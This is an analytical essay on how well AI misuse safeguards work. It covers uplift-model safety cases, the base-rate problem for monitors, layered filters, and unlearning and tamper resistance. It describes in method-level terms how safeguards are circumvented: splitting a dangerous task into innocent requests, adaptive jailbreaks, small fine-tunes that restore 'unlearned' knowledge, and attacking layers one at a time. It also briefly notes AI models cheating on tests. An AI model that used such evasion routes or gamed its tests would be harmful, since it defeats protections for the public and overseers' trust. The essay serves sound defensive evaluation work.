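Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 100 attempts a year and each success does one unit of damage. Half of the attackers give up after one month, 40% after three months and 10% after a year, so the average attempt lasts 2.9 months. Each month of work adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of success without AI and 0.4 points with the unguarded model. Yearly harm is therefore 100 × 0.001 × 2.9 = 0.29 units without AI and 100 × 0.004 × 2.9 = 1.16 units with the unguarded model. Safeguards could remove at most the difference, 0.87 units a year.

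| Situation | Chance of success per month | Yearly harm | Harm prevented | Share of uplift removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.1% | 0.29 | | |
| Unguarded model | 0.4% | 1.16 | 0 | 0 |
| Safeguards double the time needed | 0.2% | 0.58 | 0.58 | 67% |
| Safeguards add 10% to the time | 0.36% | 1.05 | 0.11 | 12% |
| Safeguards double the time, but attackers switch to a rival's unguarded model | 0.3% | 0.87 | 0.29 | 33% |

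In the last row, the rival model is worse than the developer's unguarded model but better than its guarded one, so attackers switch to the rival and half of the benefit disappears. If the safeguards added only 10%, attackers would do better to stay with the developer's model.

Attackers can also do without AI altogether, which sets a floor that the equations omit. Safeguards that made everything take five times as long would give a yearly harm of 0.23 by the formula, less than the 0.29 that attackers cause with no AI at all. A sensible attacker would stop using the model before that point. (An attacker who wasn't sensible might waste months on it, and then the safeguards really would push harm below the floor.)

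The harm attackers could do with ordinary tools also changes over time. Anthropic's draft scale for rating cybersecurity jailbreaks gives the example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, when, the company assumes, no other tool could find the flaw. Today every scanner detects it, so the same jailbreak would get the lowest rating. If ordinary tools in the earlier numerical example improved from 0.1% to 0.2% per month, the most harm any safeguard could prevent would drop from 0.87 units to 0.58.

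The UK AI Security Institute found that the expert time needed to get past safeguards against biological misuse had risen 40-fold, to about seven hours. In the example, if a month has 160 working hours and every attacker can find a jailbreak in seven hours and then use it freely, each attacker loses about 4% of a month. Yearly harm then falls from 1.16 to 1.14, so the safeguards remove about 2% of the uplift. If novices need ten times as long as the expert did, yearly harm falls to about 0.99 and the safeguards remove 20%. A 40-fold increase in the time needed to break a model may therefore do little to stop people who are prepared to work for months, at least if lost time is the only obstacle.

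Averages can mislead here as well. Clymer and colleagues treat E(r) as a random quantity because some attackers get through faster than others. Safeguards could double the average time needed by tripling it for half of the attackers, while the other half use a shared jailbreak and lose no time. Yearly harm would then be 0.77, most of it caused by the half with the jailbreak, compared with 0.58 if the time doubled for every attacker.

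I've drawn the success curves in this example as straight lines, and real ones probably bend.

If the early months of an attack are mostly groundwork, the chance of success might grow with the square of the time invested. Doubling the time an attack requires would then cut harm by three quarters instead of half, unless the attackers fell back on working without AI.

### When a jailbreak spreads after release

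Clymer and colleagues give their developer three rules for handling jailbreaks that appear after release. The developer releases the model only if estimated risk is below its limit, keeps the red team working for as long as the model is available, and corrects the problem within a month if the estimate starts to rise towards the limit. In an extreme case, the correction is to restrict access to the model.

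To check whether responding within a month is fast enough, the paper simulates a sudden failure of the safeguards. Attackers start at random times. On a chosen day a universal jailbreak appears, and from then on the guarded model behaves like the unguarded one. Attackers already partway through an attempt keep their progress and advance faster. With the paper's illustrative settings, three months pass before yearly risk exceeds the limit, so a one-month response would be in time.

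The delay arises because attempts take time. In the worked example, with safeguards that double the time, harm starts at a yearly rate of 0.58. If each success is counted when the attempt ends, the rate rises to 0.78 one month after the jailbreak appears, 0.98 after three months and 1.16 after a year. A developer with a limit of 0.9 therefore has a little over two months to act. With a limit of 0.7, it has about 18 days, so the one-month rule fails. Clymer and colleagues accept that a month would also be too slow for any harm a user could cause within days.

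The simulation assumes that the jailbreak doesn't attract new attackers, which seems optimistic if the jailbreak is widely reported. Restricting access also doesn't stop people from using answers they already have.

A bigger practical problem is that the month begins when the developer identifies the risk, and the developer may never hear about the jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that developers set their own timetables for fixes and that outsiders can't see how fast they respond. When Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to SpaceXAI in October 2025, with evidence that it had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, he received only an automated reply.

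The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 shows that a faster response is possible. Government restrictions forced Anthropic to withdraw the model and lasted 19 days, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. Anthropic began restoring access the day after they ended. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* reports that the new filter rejects harmless programming tasks more often. But Anthropic was acting under a government order, so the case doesn't show that a developer would withdraw a profitable model because its own estimate had crossed a threshold.

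### Testing the six assumptions

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the uplift model. They say some are false, but that a developer can make all of them conservative, so that any error overstates the risk.

The model assumes that novices succeed only if they spend at least two weeks on an attempt. This is plausible for making a virus, since few novices in the laboratory trial managed the core tasks in eight weeks. It is much less plausible for cybersecurity, where a single answer might contain a working attack. Suppose the safeguards block 99 of 100 requests, but the one that gets through gives each of the 100 attackers a 1% chance of success within a day. That adds one unit of harm a year, nearly as much as the AI causes without safeguards in the worked example, even though the red team's curve looks excellent. Clymer and colleagues concede that their safety case is hard to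 justify where a few requests can cause significant harm, and they leave fast-moving threats, which are a good part of what people worry about, as an open problem.

A related assumption is that attackers make a fixed number of requests per day and gain little from making more. This fits someone who asks a chatbot a few questions and then returns to the laboratory. But an AI agent can carry out many steps of a cyberattack after one instruction, so the number of requests or days is a poor measure of the attacker's progress.

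The assumption I would question first is that the time an attempt takes is the only way the AI affects risk.

Safeguards can also work in ways other than adding time. A developer that reports someone to the police may end the attempt altogether, which added hours can't properly represent. Fear of being caught could also keep people from trying. The safeguards that add only 10% to the time prevent 0.11 units of harm. If they also scare half of the attackers into working without AI, yearly harm falls to 0.67 and the safeguards prevent 0.49, more than four times as much.

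The uplift model can also underestimate harm, because it includes only AI's effect on the chance of success. AI may also increase the damage from each success or the number of people who try. Murray and colleagues estimated separately how AI changes the number of cyberattackers, how often they attack, how likely they are to succeed and how much damage they do. All four factors contributed to the increase in risk across the different types of attack, and none dominated.

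This also counts against the assumption that a fixed number of attempts occur each year, spread evenly. If an unguarded model doubled the number of attempts in the worked example, yearly harm would be 2.32 units. Safeguards that doubled the time and brought attempts back to 100 would prevent 1.74 units, three times the original estimate. Nobody has good data on whether safeguards discourage attempts this much.

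Clymer and colleagues also assume that attempts are independent. Expected harm is a sum over attempts, so it doesn't depend on this assumption as long as each attempt's chance of success is estimated correctly. But attackers who share jailbreaks or train each other raise one another's chances, and a red team whose members work alone will miss this. Linked attempts also make very bad years more likely, even if the average harm stays the same.

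The remaining assumption is that attackers send the guarded model the same requests, in the same order, as they would send the unguarded one. Real attackers can skip a question that the model refuses and look up the answer elsewhere. The red team may choose any order, which makes the test harsher in one respect, since testers can collect the easiest answers first. But E(r) counts requests regardless of which ones they are. If the one step that novices can't manage alone is also the hardest to get past the safeguards, a tester could get answers to 90% of the requests and still have nothing that works. The paper suggests a variant that would help, which scores testers on the stage of the attack where they got the fewest answers.

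Even if all its assumptions were correct, the calculation would cover only novices, whom the paper defines as people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. The safety case therefore needs a separate argument that the model adds no serious risk through anyone else. That argument was easier to make in 2025 than it is for a model like Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic says could, without safeguards, significantly help well-resourced attackers.

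### Are guessed numbers better than none?

Clymer and colleagues list only "expert assessment" as evidence at several of the most important points in the safety case. Experts judge whether the requests are representative, whether the assumptions are conservative, and what numbers to put into the equations. One objection is that much of the final figure is guesswork, and it may reassure people only because it looks like a measurement.

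Other industries have had this problem. *The Science and Superstition of Quantitative Risk Assessment* (2012) argues that logical reasoning supports people's faith in risk estimates but empirical evidence doesn't. In *Zen and safety cases* (2017), Haddon-Cave, a judge, describes the safety case that contractors prepared in 2004 and 2005 for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. The safety case was long and concluded that the aircraft was safe, but it missed obvious risks. A Nimrod was lost in September 2006 after refuelling in the air. Haddon-Cave concluded that safety cases had created a culture of "paper safety" and "lulled people into a sense of false security".

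Experts have so far guessed poorly about AI and biology. Parry and colleagues report that before the laboratory trial, the median virologist expected 30% of novices to complete the core tasks without AI and 40% with it. The actual rates were both below 7%. Superforecasters came closer, at 8% and 16%, but they expected AI to double the success rate. A developer that had used the virologists' estimate for p_none would have started with a number more than four times too high.

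Even with real data, the estimate can still vary widely. In the worked example, safeguards that double the time would prevent 0.38 units of harm a year if AI multiplied novices' success by 2.62, the top of the trial's plausible range, but none if AI gave no uplift, which is also within that range.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns that tying big decisions to a risk limit gives companies a reason to produce artificially low estimates. With this many uncertain inputs, a developer could get below its limit by choosing the favourable end of several reasonable ranges, without stating anything false.

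Clymer and colleagues call theirs a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, but argue that an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none, provided that people are cautious about results that depend heavily on the details. They suggest cautious inputs as one way to handle the uncertainty, but warn that too much caution amounts to "crying wolf" and burdens companies for no reason. Murray and colleagues add that specific numbers let experts see exactly where they disagree, which is difficult when everyone just calls a risk "moderate".

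This reply is fairly convincing for comparisons but much less so for totals. The number of attempts and the damage per success are probably the hardest inputs to guess, but they cancel out when calculating the share of uplift removed. In the worked example, safeguards that double the time remove two thirds of the uplift whether there are 10 attempts a year or 10,000. The share also isn't very sensitive to the model's strength. If the unguarded model's monthly figure ranged from 0.2% to 1%, the share would range from 100% to 56%, while the harm prevented would vary fivefold, from 0.29 to 1.45 units. A developer could reasonably use these estimates to choose between two safeguards and still have little idea whether either keeps the risk below a fixed limit.

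Inputs that are cautious about the remaining risk, as a safety case needs, can exaggerate the harm prevented. If experts cautiously double their estimate of what the unguarded model can do, from 0.4% to 0.8% a month, the remaining harm doubles to 1.16 units, and the harm that the safeguards appear to prevent doubles too. Anyone who quotes a figure from a safety case as evidence of a safeguard's benefit should check whether its inputs were deliberately set high or low.

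Confidence in an argument also falls as it depends on more components. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examined a seven-component part of a safety case arguing that a model lacks the ability to cause serious cyber harm. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, a reader would need 99.3% confidence in each component. With 90% confidence in each, overall confidence would be about 48%. These figures assume that the components are independent and all necessary, and Barrett and colleagues note that several different arguments for the same claim might provide more confidence. They also found that trying to assign the probabilities improved the safety case, even though the probabilities were hard to defend.

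A sensible precaution, recommended by Clymer and Gabrieli in 2024, is to have someone write a "risk case" arguing that the system is dangerous, and to review it alongside the case for safety. A critic filling in the same table of symbols would probably choose quite different numbers, and the gap between the two estimates would give decision-makers a better idea of the uncertainty than either estimate alone.

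Experts can also estimate the outcome directly, without equations. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top general forecasters. The median expert put the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028 at 0.3%. That estimate rose to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. It fell to 0.4% if leading models also had to be closed and protected against jailbreaks, and companies that sell synthetic DNA had to screen their customers and orders.

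By that estimate, the measures together would remove about 90% of the added risk. The survey doesn't separate the effect of the AI safeguards from that of DNA screening, which would also stop people who had jailbroken a model or never used one. The experts also had to guess how well anti-jailbreak measures would work once in place. The red team's testing should help to establish this.

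## Do monitors and layered safeguards work on real traffic?

Almost all the requests a red team sends to a safeguard are harmful, but nearly all requests to a popular product are harmless. A monitor with an excellent test score can therefore be wrong about almost everything it flags once deployed.

### When misuse is rare

Suppose a service has 100 million conversations a day, of which 100 are seriously harmful. Its monitor catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.05% of the rest. Anthropic's final Constitutional Classifiers would refuse the same share of queries. Each day the monitor flags 95 harmful conversations and about 50,000 harmless ones, so only about one flagged conversation in 527 is harmful.

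On a test set that was half harmful, more than 99.9% of the same monitor's flags would be right. The difference comes from the base rate, the share of conversations that are harmful to begin with. *Agentic Security* (2026), a paper on AI-driven security testing, applies Bayes' rule to this problem:

Share of flags that are true = πη / (πη + (1 − π)φ)

Here π is the base rate, η is the share of harmful conversations that the monitor catches, and φ is its false-alarm rate. If the base rate is one in a million, the false-alarm rate must also be about one in a million for even half of the flags to be right. The paper reports the same problem in red-teaming, where an automated scorer counted many jailbreaks as successful, but most were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase.

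A larger share of flags are correct when the misuse is common. If 10,000 of the day's conversations were fraud attempts, the monitor would flag 9,500 of them along with the same 50,000 harmless ones, so about one flag in six would be correct.

For rare misuse, a developer can run a second, more careful check on the flags. If it keeps 99% of the true flags and 1% of the false ones, 594 flags remain, about 94 of them true. At five minutes per flag, reading the original 50,095 would take more than 500 people working eight-hour days, while reading the remaining 594 would take about six.

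The 1% rate has to hold for conversations that the first stage wrongly flagged, such as a toxicologist's questions or a novelist's murder plot. These are harder to clear than ordinary conversations, so a rate measured on ordinary traffic will probably be too optimistic. If the second stage still flagged 10% of them, reviewers would have to read about 5,000 of these conversations a day.

Reviewers can count false alarms because they read the flags, but missed cases are much harder to count. In the example, the first stage misses five harmful conversations a day among nearly 100 million, so someone who read 10,000 unflagged conversations would have about a 0.05% chance of finding one. Developers therefore rely on test cases they have made or collected, and the measured miss rate depends heavily on which cases they use. *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* (Griffin, Makins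 and colleagues, 2026) found that the measured miss rate of a monitor OpenAI once used in production ranged from 0.5% to 23.0%, depending on how well prepared the test attacks were. If the monitor in the example missed 23 harmful conversations a day instead of five, the number of flags would fall from about 50,095 to 50,077, and the reviewers wouldn't notice.

The miss rate may be higher than 23% for some kinds of harm. *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK): Human-Centered AI Safety for Youth* (Saha, Yu and Wang, 2026) cites a study in which the best moderation system missed about one in three risky interactions between young people and AI. Its review of 100 studies found that researchers had tested few of the proposed protections and had often measured technical performance rather than whether anyone was safer.

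### What happens after a flag

A flag reduces risk only if somebody, or some other system, acts on it in time and the action works.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes what the company does when its automated systems flag possible violence. Trained reviewers read the conversation in context and dismiss the flag, escalate it or decide that the user has broken the rules. If the offence merits a ban, OpenAI aims to close all of the user's accounts immediately and tries to stop them from opening new ones. Users can appeal. OpenAI investigates the most serious cases further and notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to others.

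OpenAI doesn't say how long flags go unread. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* reports that a tiny group cannot keep up with the millions of messages it has to search.

Delays like this can matter more than the detection rate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a monitor detects 95% of harmful users, reviewers reach half of those cases in time, the company acts on 80% of the cases reached in time, and half of those actions stop the user. The whole process then stops 19% of harmful users. Raising detection to 99% would increase that to about 20%, while reaching every case in time would double it to 38%.

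The shooting at Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026 shows how a correct flag can fail to prevent harm. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026), police alleged that the 18-year-old suspect shot about 33 people, eight of whom died, and then killed herself. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, told the Canadian government in a letter that an automated system had detected the suspect's ChatGPT account in June 2025. OpenAI banned the account after human reviewers examined it, but didn't tell the police because it saw no "credible and imminent planning". OpenAI discovered the suspect's second account only after her name became public.

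The plaintiffs in lawsuits covered by OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) give a different account of the decision. They allege that OpenAI's investigators saw a credible threat and recommended alerting the police, and that the company's global affairs team overruled them. O'Leary says OpenAI would refer the same account today under its revised rules. Nobody can know whether a referral would have prevented the shooting. But the case would count as a success in enforcement statistics, because the flag was correct, a person reviewed it and OpenAI banned the account.

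In another case, described in *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026), a Florida man repeatedly told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, local police arrested him, and he pleaded guilty. This is much better evidence of risk reduction than a ban, although it is still uncertain what he would have done. He had told ChatGPT that he had bought several guns, but his lawyer later said he owned none.

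OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no baseline for judging that number (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). The number could reflect careful selection of the worst cases or a threshold that still lets many dangerous people through.

### Deterrence

Monitoring can also prevent harm by deterring people who know about it. How well this works depends on what they expect to happen if they are caught. Referrals to the police probably deter people more than bans do, because a ban matters little to someone who can open another account, while a police visit is serious. Deterrence also depends more on what people believe about the monitor than on how good it is, so a weak monitor that people think is effective might prevent some harm until they learn otherwise.

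There seems to be no good measurement of how many people AI monitoring deters. Some users are clearly not worried about it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) mentions scam workers in Cambodia who asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer". A company's records include only the people whom monitoring failed to deter. Of those it did deter, some may have given up, and others may have moved to an open-weight model on their own computer, where no developer monitors them.

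### What disruption reports can show

Developers publish accounts of the misuse they have stopped. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company had disrupted more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025. Such reports are good evidence that misuse happens and that monitors catch some of it, but much weaker evidence of how much harm the bans prevented.

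In one case from OpenAI's February 2026 report, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The user later had ChatGPT edit status reports, which suggested the campaign had gone ahead without it. OpenAI banned the account. The refusal and the ban were both correct, but they may have prevented little, because the wider operation had hundreds of staff and ran its own AI models.

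OpenAI says in its 2025 report that malicious users mostly add AI to old methods to work faster, and don't gain new offensive abilities from its models. If so, a ban usually makes a criminal group only somewhat less efficient until it finds a substitute. OpenAI also describes an influence operation, probably Russian, that came back after an earlier disruption and used ChatGPT to write video prompts that seemed intended for other companies' models.

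Estimates of the damage are also unreliable. In February 2026, OpenAI described a romance scam that seemed to be targeting hundreds of people at a time and taking in thousands of dollars a day. Those figures come from what the scammers typed into ChatGPT, and OpenAI says it couldn't verify them. Even if they are right, the ban prevented only the difference between what the scammers would have stolen with ChatGPT and what they stole after losing it.

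Counts of banned accounts are larger but harder to interpret. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) reports 690,000 bans in the first half of 2025. Anthropic banned another 1.45 million accounts in the second half and, according to *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), 11.4 million in the first half of 2026, nearly eight times as many as in the previous six months. The increase could reflect more misuse, more users or better detection. The 2026 total also includes people who broke the terms of service or connected from unsupported countries, so many of the bans may be unrelated to dangerous use.

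Appeals give some idea of how often bans are wrong. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026 and overturned 42,000 bans, about 11% of those appealed and 0.4% of all bans. The true error rate could be higher than 0.4%, because some wrongly banned people may not appeal, and lower than 11%, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal.

No such figure exists for the misuse that Anthropic missed. Without it, a rise in bans could mean either that a company is catching a larger share of misuse or that misuse is growing and the company is catching the same share. The UK AI Security Institute built a monitor to find AI models cheating on tests, and it sensibly treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases.

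Tips from outside could help estimate the total number of criminal networks using a developer's models. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network that the company began investigating after a lead from WhatsApp. Suppose a developer's monitors find 80 networks in a year and outsiders report 20, of which 10 are already among the 80. The monitors caught half of the networks that outsiders reported, so if they also caught half of the rest, there are about 160. Ecologists estimate fish populations in much the same way. The estimate will be too low if monitors and outsiders tend to notice the same careless criminals, but it would be more informative than a count of bans alone.

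### Harm spread over many harmless requests

Some misuse is hard to detect because no single request is harmful. A person can split a dangerous task into questions that a student or an engineer might ask, and combine the answers elsewhere. A monitor that evaluates each conversation separately may have nothing to flag.

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether splitting a task into innocent-looking requests gets around a model's refusals. It used 50 difficult biology questions that well-protected models refuse and weaker, unprotected models get wrong. When the researchers asked GPT-5 the questions directly, they got correct answers to 1.3%. When they split up each task and had a weak model assemble the results, they got 50.6%, compared with 18.7% for the best ordinary jailbreak in the study. The questions were multiple choice, so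 some of the correct answers were due to luck, and answering a test question is very different from causing harm. Still, the refusals protected much less than the direct test suggested.

The team then tried to detect these requests. They scored each detector by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen harmful item above a harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. A standard classifier that looked at one request at a time scored 0.60 on these requests and 0.71 on ordinary jailbreaks. Training it on examples of the attack raised the 0.60 to 0.76.

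Tracking users' requests over time worked better. Brown and colleagues kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious requests and had a language model read them together. This raised the score from 0.76 to 0.79 with a small model and from 0.71 to 0.86 with a larger one. But precision, the share of flags that were correct, fell as attackers mixed in more harmless requests.

A score of 0.86 is a real improvement, but it isn't enough for automatic bans. If the scores of harmful and harmless users follow bell curves of equal width, catching 80% of harmful users with this detector would mean flagging about a quarter of harmless ones. The test was harder than real traffic in one respect, because even its harmless requests concerned sensitive science. Most ordinary users would be easier to clear. A developer could reasonably use such a detector to choose which users' histories to review more closely.

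The method also works only if a developer can connect all of a person's requests. The Frontier Model Forum warns that people can spread requests across accounts, and the disruption reports show criminals using several companies' models for different parts of a job, so no single company sees the whole pattern. Keeping longer histories would help with some of this, but it would reduce everyone else's privacy.

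### Do layers fail together?

How much a second safeguard adds depends on whether it misses the same things as the first. If two layers examine the same request and miss harmful ones at rates p₁ and p₂, then

Chance that both miss = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, point out that people who recommend layering usually assume that ρ is zero without measuring it. For two layers that each miss 10%, the assumption makes a big difference.

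| Correlation between misses | Both layers miss | Second layer's miss rate on what the first let through |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 nearly doubles the number of attacks that get through. At 0.5, a second layer is still useful because it stops almost half of the attacks the first one misses, but that is far below the share it stops when tested alone.

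Attackers also have a reason to look for weaknesses that layers share. Two filters trained on similar examples may both fail on the same unfamiliar kind of request, and an attacker who finds one such request can keep using it. The average correlation on ordinary traffic is then a poor guide to how the layers will perform against that attacker. Layers also protect less when attackers can work on them one at a time. If an attacker needs 100 tries to pass each of two independent layers, passing both at once takes about 10,000 tries. But if the system reveals which layer blocked a request, and the attacker can learn to pass each layer separately, it may take only about 200.

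There is little evidence on real combinations of safeguards, and most of it is discouraging. Nasr and colleagues found in 2025 that their adaptive attacks still worked against several filters combined. Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around a small open model and compared attacks on each one separately with attacks on the whole system.

One safeguard, a large classifier, provided almost all of the protection. Alone it let through 3% of attacks, and the full stack let through 2%, a difference too small to mean much. Without that classifier, the other six together let through 57%. The best of the six let through 65% by itself, and the expected rate for all six, based on separate tests, was 47%, so stacking them gave less than half of the expected benefit. None of the four pairs of safeguards tested did better than the stronger member of the pair.

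When Alotaibi and Ahmed set the layers' thresholds to block only 1% of ordinary instructions, four of the seven layers contributed almost nothing, each stopping at most 30 of 800 attack prompts. The system had perhaps three effective defences, so counting its layers would overstate its protection.

The safeguards tended to fail on the same harmful requests, apparently because some requests were easier to get through than others, rather than because the safeguards worked in similar ways. Two runs of the same attack on the unprotected model also succeeded on much the same requests. When the researchers adjusted for how easy each request was, 71% of the correlation among the six weaker safeguards disappeared. If this holds more widely, choosing filters with different designs won't be enough to make them fail independently.

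When any layer can block a request on its own, false alarms accumulate across layers. The two-stage monitor in the first example avoids this because both stages must flag a request to block it, but it misses more harmful requests as a result. The seven-layer stack refused 83 of 100 harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, compared with 8 for the model without safeguards. Combining the refusals from the separate tests had predicted 60 for the stack.

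These numbers are a poor guide to commercial products because the study used old, small models and mostly simple safeguards. Even the strong classifier's 3% rose to 19% under a different kind of attack. *An Inline Control Architecture for Language Models in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2026) reports a more encouraging result, in which a group of AI judges placed after the model caught attacks that had evaded earlier layers. But the test set was fixed, so the result is weak evidence about attackers who target the whole system.

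Layers that don't read the conversation at all, such as checks on orders for synthetic DNA, are probably the best candidates for independence.

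## Which mitigations turned out to be hollow, and what gave them away?

Several well-known safety measures looked strong until outsiders tested them or people began to rely on them. Some then failed almost completely, and others gave much less protection than their makers claimed. In most cases, a careful reader of the original claim could have found a reason to doubt it.

### Unlearning that hid knowledge

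Machine unlearning aims to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, whereas refusal training leaves it there. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) proposed unlearning as a safeguard, arguing that an unlearned model lacks the knowledge an attacker needs even if it is jailbroken. They wrote 4,157 multiple-choice questions to test for knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons, and developed an early version of the unlearning method now called RMU.

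The method gives a finished model some extra training with two aims. When the model reads hazardous text, the training pushes its internal activity (the numbers it computes along the way) from a pattern that goes with "expert" towards one that goes with "novice". When the model reads ordinary Wikipedia text, the training keeps that activity as it was. The quantity to minimise is

L = L_forget + α × L_retain

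Here L_forget is the distance from the novice-like pattern on hazardous text, L_retain is the change on ordinary text, and α is the weight on L_retain.

After unlearning, Zephyr-7B's score fell from 65.5% to 29.3% on the biology questions, where guessing gives 25%, but only from 58.5% to 57.0% on a test of general knowledge. Li and colleagues also searched the model's internal activity for the missing answers and did little better than guessing. They then tried an automated jailbreak on a larger model. It succeeded against the original version in under 50 steps, but got only gibberish from the unlearned version after 2,500. The jailbreak test used one biology prompt and one cybersecurity prompt, yet Li and colleagues wrote in its heading that unlearning with the method "is Robust to Adversarial Attacks".

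In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024), Łucki, Wei and colleagues attacked the published RMU version of Zephyr-7B. They compared it with NPO, another unlearning method, and with ordinary safety training that taught the model to refuse the same topics. Unlike the original researchers, they assumed the attacker could inspect and alter the model.

| Accuracy on the biology questions | RMU | NPO | Safety training |
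|---|---|---|---|
| Before any attack | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| After an adapted version of the automated jailbreak | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| After further training on ten harmless examples | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |

The unprotected model scored 64.4%, so ten harmless examples restored about 92% of the accuracy that RMU had removed. Ten examples on other subjects can't teach a model dangerous virology, so the knowledge must still have been there. RMU was easier to reverse than ordinary safety training and NPO was harder, but a thousand harmless examples undid all three.

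The jailbreak result weakens the original claim most, because Łucki and colleagues used a modified form of the attack that had failed in the first paper. But searching for this jailbreak requires access to the model's internals, which users of a closed model don't have. Unlearning may therefore give a closed model some protection, but the evidence doesn't support trusting it more than refusal training.

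Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a neat test to distinguish removal from hiding. They started with facts that nobody could infer from one another, such as the years in which various events happened. They applied unlearning to all of them, retrained the model on four fifths of them and tested it on the rest. If the held-back facts return, the retraining can't have taught them, so the model must have kept them. The score is

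Recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model on the held-back facts ÷ accuracy of the original model on them

with both models retrained in the same way. For facts from a model's original training, the rate was at least 88% with every method they tested, provided that the unlearning had left the model's other abilities mostly intact.

The 88% recovery rate overstates how much knowledge came back, because a model that had lost everything would still get some answers right by guessing. If the original model scores 70% on four-choice questions, guessing alone would score 25%, which is a recovery rate of about 36%. A rate of 88% then means that roughly 80% of the accuracy above guessing has come back. This is still a poor result for a method meant to remove knowledge.

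The exception was a set of invented birthdays that Deeb and Roger had taught the model shortly before. With two of the three unlearning methods, the recovery rate for these was below 35%, close to what guessing would produce. Recently added facts may be easier to remove. If so, researchers who test unlearning by teaching a model made-up facts and then deleting them will overestimate how well it works on knowledge from the original training, the kind that matters for weapons.

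Readers of the first paper could have noticed that its robustness test covered only two prompts. Li and colleagues also acknowledged that their method doesn't stop people from retraining an open model to recover the knowledge.

Later work hasn't restored the original promise. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should say "unlearning" only when a model ends up roughly the same as one retrained from scratch without the data. By that standard, they say, the WMDP questions measure whether a method suppresses an ability, and many other tests reward a model for failing to answer. They cite a 2025 study in which compressing a model's weights, a routine way to save memory, could bring back supposedly forgotten information. The retraining standard is hard to apply to hazardous knowledge. As Rando and colleagues point out, similar or identical content may appear in many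 parts of the training data, so it's unclear what the retrained model should leave out.

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey from July, still treats the study by Łucki and colleagues as the most comprehensive attack on leading methods. It also describes newer techniques that aim to make unlearning harder to reverse with small changes to the model. In November, *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reported that its new method scored lower than RMU on the WMDP biology and cybersecurity questions. RMU's scores were already close to chance, so a lower score is little evidence that the knowledge is gone.

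### Open models that were supposed to resist tampering

Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can try to train its safeguards away. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) proposed TAR, which simulates such attacks during training and adjusts the model so that they fail. The paper described TAR as the first method to hold up under the rigorous red-teaming its researchers considered, and concluded that progress on tamper resistance is tractable.

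In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) re-evaluated TAR and an earlier method called RepNoise. They found that small changes to the attack, such as a different random starting point or order of training examples, could be enough to defeat safeguards that had survived their designers' tests. They mainly argued that durability is so hard to evaluate that researchers can easily mislead people about it, and that researchers should limit their claims to precisely defined attackers.

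Deeb and Roger got a similar result with RepNoise. They tried many training settings on the protected model and eventually recovered as much accuracy as they got by training the original. They also note that the TAR paper had itself demonstrated a weakness to parameter-efficient fine-tuning, a popular kind of training that takes little compute and adjusts only a small number of values. Readers of that paper could therefore see a sign of the problem from the start.

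This weakness is serious because people already use such methods to cause harm. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026) report in *Position* that offenders who create child sexual abuse material use simple software to fine-tune open models in this way, and that defences against it are still lacking.

Attackers can also keep retraining an open-weight model in private until one run works, which they can't do with a closed model. They can then share the altered model, so nobody who downloads it has to repeat the work. Because one successful run is enough, a designer who reports that a typical attack fails has measured the wrong thing.

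### Why filtering the training data held up better

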